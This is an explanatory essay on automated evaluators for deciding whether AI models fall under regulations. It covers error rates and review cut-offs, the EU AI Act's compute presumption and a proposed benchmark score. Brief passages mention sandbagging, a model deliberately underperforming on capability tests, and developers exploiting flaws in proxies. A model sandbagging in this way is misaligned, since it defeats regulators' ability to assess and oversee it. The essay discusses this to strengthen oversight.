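# Automated evaluators for deciding whether a neural network is covered by a regulation: accuracy and readable results

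## What a coverage decision is and how its errors are counted

Some rules on artificial intelligence apply only to models that took a great deal of computing power to train, that have a dangerous ability, or that a company puts to a sensitive use. A coverage decision settles whether such a rule applies to a particular model, and it must be made before anyone can judge whether the developer has obeyed the rule. An automated evaluator is a system that tests or inspects a model, or reads evidence about it, and returns a verdict or recommendation on coverage. No regulator is known to rely on an automated evaluator alone, but several laws, proposals and company practices already include parts of such a system.

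*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) describes a hypothetical law that fines anyone who exports a neural network's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network does) without permission. The law covers a network only if the computing for its training cost more than $10 million and the network gives real help to someone without advanced training in synthetic biology who tries to engineer a pathogen. Real help means raising the person's chance of success by 50%, or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with using only the internet. Suppose a company has spent $12 million on computing for a language model and wants to send the weights to a partner abroad. Does the law cover this model?

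Invoices are enough to decide the part about cost. The part about pathogens is much harder, and O'Keefe and Frazier note that current methods for measuring such "uplift" rely heavily on manual work by experts, which a large firm can afford and a small one may not. They therefore add a clause under which the law takes effect only once the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can decide coverage. The system may wrongly flag at most 1% of uncovered networks and wrongly pass at most 1% of covered ones. It must cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to all affected firms on fair terms, and produce an "easily interpretable summary of its analysis for additional human review". All the figures in the bill and the clause are placeholders for a legislature to fill in. O'Keefe and Frazier also concede that the law could take effect too late if the dangerous ability arrives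 before the evaluator, and that a malicious developer could use the evaluator as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to regulate.

### Coverage and compliance

Even if the $12 million model is covered, the company breaks the law only if it exports the weights without permission. Whether it does so is a separate question of compliance. A model outside the rule can still be dangerous.

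Most software in this area checks compliance. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes automated checks for some of the duties in the EU's AI Act. On one chatbot, the checks reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. The findings included a lack of human oversight and a missing label that the Act requires. Each finding presupposes that the duty applied to the chatbot. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between assessment (evaluating what an AI system can do and its effects) and verification (checking claims about a system and confirming compliance). A coverage evaluator mostly does assessment, but it also needs verification whenever its evidence comes from the developer.

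It often comes from the developer, and sometimes the developer makes the whole decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a rule may fail through widespread "null compliance" when each company alone decides whether the rule applies to it. This risk is much of the reason for having an evaluator that someone other than the developer can run.

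### Compute, capability and use

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds that value. AI laws and proposals mostly use training compute or capability as the quantity, or else they are based on intended use instead of a number.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53, in the definition that O'Keefe and Frazier quote, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ have "high impact capabilities". Compute is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the property the rule is about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for accepting this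 proxy. Tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it.

Compute is only loosely connected to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a more distant one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) regard compute as the most suitable metric currently available, but they want regulators to use it only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study. Compute counts are also less reliable than they look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the three jurisdictions it compared all rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them.

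A capability test measures what a model can do, which makes it the natural choice for rules against misuse. Bommasani and colleagues compare it to the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product. This comparison makes AI testing look slightly more reliable than it is, because capability results, unlike lead measurements, depend on how skillfully the tester prompts the model. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins but can test capabilities only once there is a model, so a capability threshold is a poor trigger for duties about how to handle training data.

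Tests of use depend on what people do with a model. *When Not to Automate* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats credit scoring, insurance risk assessment and employment decisions as high-risk. The same network can therefore be part of a covered product at a bank and an uncovered one at a publisher. Labels are a weak guide to use. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a proposal for regulating systems that infer what people think or feel, would base coverage on an output's documented or actual function, so that a company could not avoid regulation by calling the output "engagement" or "personalisation". Benchmarks run on the network alone cannot determine that function, so the evaluator has to read documents or watch the deployed system.

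### The parts of an automated evaluator

An evaluator for the $12 million model would start with evidence, namely invoices, training logs, documentation and access to the model. The next step is measurement, which turns the evidence into a quantity. Measuring cost means adding up the expenses. Measuring uplift means running tests, and the score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. The score will be too low if elicitation is weak, or if the developer or the model deliberately keeps it below what the model can do, which is called sandbagging.

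The next step is to establish the threshold. A statute may state it outright, as with the $10 million, or officials may have to translate a legal phrase about engineering pathogens into a score on some test, which takes a good deal of judgement. The evaluator then compares the measurement with the threshold to reach a verdict, which is more useful if it includes a probability. It also produces a readable summary of the evidence and reasons for a human reviewer to check. Finally, a person with legal authority confirms the verdict, overturns it or orders more tests.

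Existing tools have only some of these parts. *AI Compliance, Inc.: The AI Audit Bot*, a vendor's description on the British government's website, describes a chat tool that tells developers which special requirements might apply to their product and writes up the result as a PDF. The tool gives a verdict and a summary, but the verdict is unlikely to be more accurate than the information the developer types in. American agencies use automated tools for enforcement. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and that the Environmental Protection Agency is experimenting with automated targeting of inspections. These tools help officials choose where to look, a more modest task than deciding whom a law binds.

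### Counting the errors

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A missed model (false negative) is one that the rule covers but the evaluator does not flag. A false alarm (false positive) is one that the rule does not cover but the evaluator flags. Sensitivity is the share of covered models that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of uncovered models that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all examined models that the rule covers.

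Suppose 500 models are examined and the rule covers 20 of them, a base rate of 4%. An evaluator with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 19 of the 20 and misses 1. It also wrongly flags 24 of the other 480, or 5%. Only 19 of its 43 flags, or 44%, are correct. Raising specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms to about 5 and raises the share of correct flags to about 80%.

| Evaluator | Covered models found | Missed models | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
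|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 19 | 1 | 24 | 44% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 19 | 1 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 18 | 2 | 4.8 | 79% |
| Passes every model | 0 | 20 | 0 | no flags |

The bottom row of the table shows how accuracy can mislead. An evaluator that passes every model is worthless, yet it is right about 480 models in 500, or 96%. The evaluator in the top row makes 25 errors and scores only 95%.

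With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of flags that are right is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless specificity is extremely high. At the 1% error rates in O'Keefe and Frazier's clause, about 80% of flags are right if the rule covers 20 models in 500, but only about 9% are right if it covers 1 in 1,000. A statute would need to define "false positive rate", because a careless reader could take it to mean the share of flags that are wrong. To keep that share below 1% in the 500-model example, the evaluator could wrongly flag only about 0.04% of uncovered models, a limit about 24 times stricter than the clause's 1%.

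Running a cheap compute filter before the evaluator raises the base rate of covered models, which adds a statistical reason for Heim and Koessler's advice about compute. If a compute threshold cuts the 500 models to 60 and keeps all 20 covered ones, the same 95% evaluator raises 2 false alarms on the 40 uncovered models, and 90% of its flags are right. At $10,000 a model, the cost falls from $5 million to $600,000. However, a covered model below the threshold never reaches the evaluator. The 40 uncovered models that pass the filter are also probably the ones most like covered models, so specificity on them may well be worse than 95%.

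### When to send a model to a human reviewer

Whether 24 false alarms are too many depends on what a false alarm costs, and on what a miss costs. Let p be the probability that the rule covers a model, given everything the evaluator has measured. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed model, each counted as the extra cost over deciding correctly, and assume that the human reviewer gets the answer right. Flagging the model does harm only if the rule does not cover it, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × F. Passing it does harm only if the rule does cover it, so the expected cost of passing is p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

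p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an official should review any model with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) probability of being covered. This includes some models that are almost certainly not covered.

In the 500-model example, the base rate of 4% is already above that cut-off, so without an evaluator the rule would require a review of all 500 models. The evaluator therefore helps by clearing models. At 95% sensitivity and specificity, it passes 457 models, of which only 1 is covered (about 0.2%), so officials can reasonably leave them unreviewed. But if a miss were more than 456 times as bad as a false alarm, even 0.2% would be too high, and officials would still have to review all 500.

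No single number can therefore define "low error rates". In the table, the evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity makes about 7 errors in all, against 25 for the one with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator with fewer errors is also the better one. If a miss is 50 times as bad, it is the worse one, because its one additional missed model outweighs the 19 false alarms it avoids. The ranking flips when a miss is about 19 times as bad. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion about software that screens transactions for money laundering. It finds that the best cut-off depends on the distribution of risk scores, how common the offence is and the relative costs of the two errors, so the cut-off can change even if the software stays the same.

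F and M depend partly on policy design. If a flag means that an official spends an afternoon reading a file, F is small. If it freezes a product launch for three months, F is large, and a developer could fairly object to a 2% cut-off. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for re-checking certified systems such as healthcare robots, finds that when failures are rare, several rules for combining warning signals all produce mostly false alarms. It proposes answering such signals with responses that impose little burden, since a new trigger rule alone would not help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar solution for deciding which companies should undergo audits, in which technically knowledgeable regulators could grant exemptions quickly. They add that different parties will tolerate false positives and false negatives to different degrees. Better testing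 will not settle that disagreement, because it is about the values of F and M.

### Errors that more testing removes, and errors that it does not

Suppose a regulation covers any model that scores at least 50% on a biology test. A model whose true long-run score is 47% would reach 50% by luck about three times in ten on a test of 100 questions, and roughly once in 700 times on a test of 2,500 independent questions. This random measurement error matters most near the threshold. More testing reduces it, but a model with a true score of 49.9% would take a very long test to classify reliably.

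Other industries have long had this problem, and they usually handle it with a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the value at which an inspector accepts an item. ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment, describes choosing acceptance limits to balance the risk of accepting bad items against the risk of rejecting good ones. An AI regulator could likewise clear only models below 45% and send the rest to a reviewer. It would use the cost rule to decide how wide to make the band.

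A proxy has a systematic error when the test measures the wrong thing. A model might answer 70% of written questions about pathogens and leave a novice no better off in a laboratory, or do badly on the questions and still be an excellent guide to the practical steps. Adding ten thousand questions of the same kind would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Brundage and colleagues give the example of compute spent on pre-training, the first and once dominant phase of training a language model. Early rules used it to identify frontier systems, but two other uses of compute have since grown in importance: reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and the computing a model does while it works on an answer. An auditor could count pre-training operations exactly and still misjudge a model that relies heavily on these. Brundage and colleagues also mention models trained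 on specialised data, which might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

Systematic errors also occur in groups. Random errors are scattered among models near the threshold, but a flaw in the proxy lets through every model built in a certain way, and developers who know about the flaw have a reason to build that way. A sensitivity of 95%, accurately measured on last year's models, could then fall sharply within a few releases. Sandbagging also produces systematic errors, since a model that holds back on a test will hold back again when the tester repeats it. The remedy for both is a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with real novices, further training of the model before the test, or an inspection of its internals.

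### What a readable summary is for

A readable summary has three purposes. It helps a reviewer catch errors, especially systematic ones, because a probability of 3% looks the same whether it rests on sound tests or on a biology quiz that the model didn't try to pass. It helps the developer contest the verdict by showing which measurement decided it and how the evaluator obtained that measurement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without letting them pressure auditors to change their conclusions. Finally, it lets the official responsible for finding that a law binds a company make that decision rather than just repeat the evaluator's output.

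These purposes require somewhat different reports. A developer contesting a verdict wants every detail, while an official with 43 flags to review wants a one-page report. Some details, such as the questions in a pathogen test, should not circulate at all. Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with redacted or summarised versions for everyone else.

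Fluent prose is not evidence that a summary is correct, particularly when a language model wrote it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which covers software that explains the inner workings of neural networks, proposes that human experts check a random sample of the software's explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones its own checks have flagged. Under this proposal, regulators would treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it had passed a human check or an experiment on the network. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes a way to test the reports. Reviewers score 240 reports on 60 policy cases for correctness, support from the cited passages, usefulness and misuse of evidence. Some of the reports come from a version of the system in which the experimenters shuffled the relevance of the evidence. If reviewers rated those reports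 as highly as the genuine ones, the evidence in the genuine ones would be adding nothing of substance.

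## The EU AI Act's compute rule for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has a coverage rule, already in force, that starts from the amount of compute used to train a model. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots) must keep a copyright policy and document the model, although some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*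 (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendments of July 2026 delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

### How a model comes under the rule

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. There is no official test for them yet, although researchers have proposed a benchmark score. In the meantime, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's website, describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of what a model can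 do.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase, but the 10²⁵ compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission adopts a delegated act (a piece of secondary legislation) to change it. If the best models keep improving, a growing share of the models above the threshold will be well short of the frontier, and the presumption will produce more false alarms.

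Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they allocate computing power before training. The two weeks can therefore run out before there is a model to test. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use for as long as the model exists.

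A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to add details such as architecture, number of parameters and training methods. The Commission then decides whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it gives weight to how far the model's compute exceeds 10²⁵. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. This keeps coverage separate from compliance, since the rule requires such safeguards of covered models.

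Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if a fact behind that decision changes substantially or proves wrong.

The Commission can also designate a model itself if the provider failed to notify it, or if a model below the compute threshold seems to have equivalent capabilities or impact. In the second case it uses the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which Prighter reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the types of input and output, and training compute. Estimated cost, training time or energy use can be used in place of compute. According to Recital 111, the annex's criteria also include the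 number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. There is no published weighting of these criteria, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions about the same model.

A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the panel and that model classification is one of their subjects. *Article 90*, on the European Commission's website, allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the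 Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

### Counting the operations

For a standard large language model, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from the way training works. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that works out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

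A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 10% below the line. However, the guidelines let a provider use any method that it believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. If the true figure is 30% lower than the estimate, the model used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it is 30% higher, the model used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The same ambiguity affects every estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that means anything from roughly 13 trillion to 24 trillion tokens.

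If the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere within the 30% margin, the probability that the 9 × 10²⁴ model is above the 10²⁵ threshold is about 31%. Under the rule for sending models to a reviewer, an official should then check this model if missing it would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The guidelines have no guard band that would require this check. Under them, the provider is to monitor its compute and give notice if the total reaches 10²⁵.

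The formula also fits some models badly. The guidelines offer it for dense networks, which use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For example, a model might have 400 billion parameters, use 40 billion of them on each token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the total parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁴ with the active ones. The second figure is much closer to the number of operations the hardware performed. An evaluator that took the total from the documentation and applied the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten, far outside the 30% margin.

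Providers can instead calculate compute from the hardware. Under the guidelines, they multiply the number of chips by the time the chips ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the percentage of peak speed achieved. The guidelines' assumptions for an Nvidia H100 chip are a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, so 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 5.1 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 10,000 chips. Chip-hours are easy to read off a bill, but utilisation is harder to check. The same chip-hours give 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.08 × 10²⁵ at 60%, which is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

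Someone also has to decide which operations count. The European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Later fine-tuning by the same provider counts, and so does the compute behind any other models whose weights the provider merged into this one. If the provider generates training data with a model and keeps that data private, it must count the cost of generating all of it, including the samples it threw away. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score outputs, and synthetic data that anyone can access. (Changes made by another company fall under a separate rule for modified models.)

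These choices can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose some of the 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, and the provider got them by having a 100-billion-parameter model generate 6 trillion tokens and discarding most of them. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
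|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the formula | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| True figure 30% lower | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| True figure 30% higher | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Estimate plus private synthetic data | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Same synthetic data, publicly accessible | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

The last two rows describe the same network with the same abilities. The Commission treats the two cases differently because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

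### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The best argument for using compute is that a provider can estimate it before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler also value that outsiders can in principle check it, since large training runs leave traces in chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. Small developers cannot afford to train models above the threshold, so the rule spares them the expense of proving that their models are weak. Most models are so far from the threshold that even a factor-of-two error in the compute estimate matters little.

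There is still little outside checking of providers' claims. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

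The argument against using compute is that its relationship to capability keeps changing, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year, and a model with that capability takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, an equally capable model will take 7.5 × 10²⁴ in two years, and the presumption will not apply to it.

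Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, causes a bigger gap because the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the large "parent" model. Suppose a parent with 500 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 20 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ is less than a third of the threshold, though the student may have inherited much of the parent's skill. Including the parent's training compute would also bring many small and harmless models under the rule because they learned from a frontier model.

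A third difficulty is that the training count excludes the computing a model does while it works on an answer. The EU's count does include reinforcement learning, so it is less outdated than a count of pre-training alone.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A threshold between the two figures would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its more capable successor. This shows that more compute no longer reliably means a more capable model, even within one company. Both models could still be above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the estimate isn't evidence that GPT-5 falls outside the EU's rule.

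The Commission's own examples show a similar mismatch at a lower threshold. It uses 10²³ FLOP, together with the kinds of output a model can produce, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. This threshold is meant to match the preamble's description of a general-purpose model as one with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Of the eight unnamed models that the guidelines use to justify the threshold, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while another with only 600 million is above it, at 1.3 × 10²³. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions for such cases. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

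Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter, and the Act uses it that way. A provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that the presumption misses. I find this reply much more convincing for models wrongly flagged than for models missed.

Providers have the information to correct a misclassification, but only those with a weak model above the compute threshold have a motive to do so. The guidelines do not require the provider of a strong model below the threshold to notify the Commission, because they treat only the compute thresholds as triggers for notification until a delegated act adds benchmarks. That leaves the Commission and the scientific panel to find such models, although they usually know less about them than the developers do.

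### The American threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore falls under the EU's presumption but below the states' threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶. Like the EU's count, California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But a developer in California cannot argue that its model is an exception, and no official can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. The state reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature treated distillation differently from the Commission. The bill it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the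 computing cost more than $5 million, though later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The American approach is easier to automate because it relies on the count alone, but it has no procedure for correcting the proxy's mistakes in individual cases.

### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model on capability grounds, and no known delegated act had changed the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection, so any designation should eventually become public.

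The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has begun enforcement with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. Mondaq notes that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Such an evaluation could help identify models that the compute rule misses, since it could supply evidence that a compute count cannot.

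### Reasons that a provider can answer

The presumption applies without an official decision whenever a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A simple calculator could automate the provider's arithmetic, if the provider enters honest figures. The legal demands increase when the Commission rejects a provider's arguments or designates a model, because it is then deciding against a particular company.

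Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and gives people the right to be heard and to see their file. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the reasoning must be clear enough for those affected to understand why the institution acted and for the court to review it. A court can annul a decision that fails this test. The European Commission's guidelines apply these principles by providing that, before rejecting a provider's arguments, it will send a draft of the decision, let the provider respond and give access to the file, with protection for confidential information. The final decision will include reasons whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.

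Suppose a provider notifies the Commission of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and argues that it is well behind the frontier. An automated evaluator returns an 88% probability that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission would need more than that number to support a decision. The legal definition compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the evaluator's summary would have to list the models used for comparison, the date, the tests and the scores. It would also have to address the provider's arguments, for example by explaining why the provider's claims of narrow training data and low benchmark forecasts don't change the result.

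The evaluator should also record which facts its verdict depends on. A provider that wins an exception must notify again if those facts change substantially, and a provider asking for reassessment of a designation must give new reasons. Providers cannot do either reliably if the original file contains only a score. Suppose the Commission accepted the exception because the model could not use software tools, and the provider adds tool use a year later. If the file lists the lack of tool use as a reason, the provider can easily see that it has to notify again.

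The provider's right to see the Commission's file is harder to reconcile with secret tests. If the evaluator relied on questions about weapons or cyberattacks, showing them to the provider could spread dangerous information and would let the provider train its next model on the answers. The Commission could disclose the test method, the scores and a few harmless sample questions, and have an independent expert check the rest. The EU's courts would have to decide whether that gives the provider enough to defend itself.

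## The proposed EU benchmark score for high-impact capabilities

The EU still has no official test for high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests one that combines a model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator has chosen.

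The proposal represents the views of Hobbhahn and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of outside experts that advised the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The JRC published their study with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They also leave open whether their method is suitable for the legal classification in Article 51. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the criteria for designating models a lower priority.

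### How the score works

To show that the method is feasible, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes each, MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The full proposal would add parts of two benchmarks for agents, models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified involves repairing bugs in real software, and MLE-bench involves machine-learning engineering. The researchers give no weights for these two, so their formula uses only the first four.

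The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first step standardises each column by subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A result of +1 on any benchmark then means the model did one standard deviation better than the average model.

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which condenses many columns of numbers into a few. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a point on a chart. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the points would form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its two standardised scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models out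 as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread.) The calculation is the same with four benchmarks, where the cloud has four dimensions.

In the JRC data, the first component accounts for 69% of the variance in the table, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The first gives the four benchmarks almost equal weight, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. Combining it with the standardisation gives a formula that a provider can apply directly to raw scores between 0 and 1:

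Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the models differ least on it. The standard deviations calculated from the weights are about 15 percentage points for GPQA-diamond and about 24 for HumanEval, so an extra point on GPQA-diamond is a larger share of the spread and adds more to the score. The final term, −5.25, gives the average model in the table a score of zero.

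Finally, the regulator picks the reference model. For illustration, the authors use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach that score, including GPT-4o. If the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79, only two would. The choice of reference model probably changes more verdicts than any technical choice in the study. The authors call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice, and by July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They leave the decision to the enforcement authority, based on legal, policy and risk considerations.

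### Why one number might be enough

The method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected benchmark results for 77 open models from 21 families and found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. In their notation, a model m in family f has capability

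S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f,

where C_m is the model's training compute, and θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues call such relationships observational scaling laws, because they come from observing existing models instead of training new ones at many sizes. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from simpler benchmarks and weaker models. This gives some support to using exam questions as a stand-in for agentic skill, at least for models of that generation.

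The efficiency terms explain how a benchmark score could correct a compute threshold, and the JRC table has examples in both directions. By its developer's published figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost four times the Act's threshold, but it scores 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, and scores 1.83. Under the compute rule, the Llama model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and DeepSeek-V3 is not. The benchmark score, with GPT-4o as the reference, gives the opposite result for both models.

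Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component is mostly a proxy for a model's size, so a regulator trying to measure ability could end up measuring the number of parameters. In Kearns's tests on a public leaderboard, a method that estimates size and abilities separately was better at predicting results on unseen benchmarks. Size does not fully explain the scores in the JRC data, since Qwen2.5-72B beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama with less than a fifth of the parameters. Still, Kearns's result is a good reason not to assume that a component measures "general capability" just because it is the largest.

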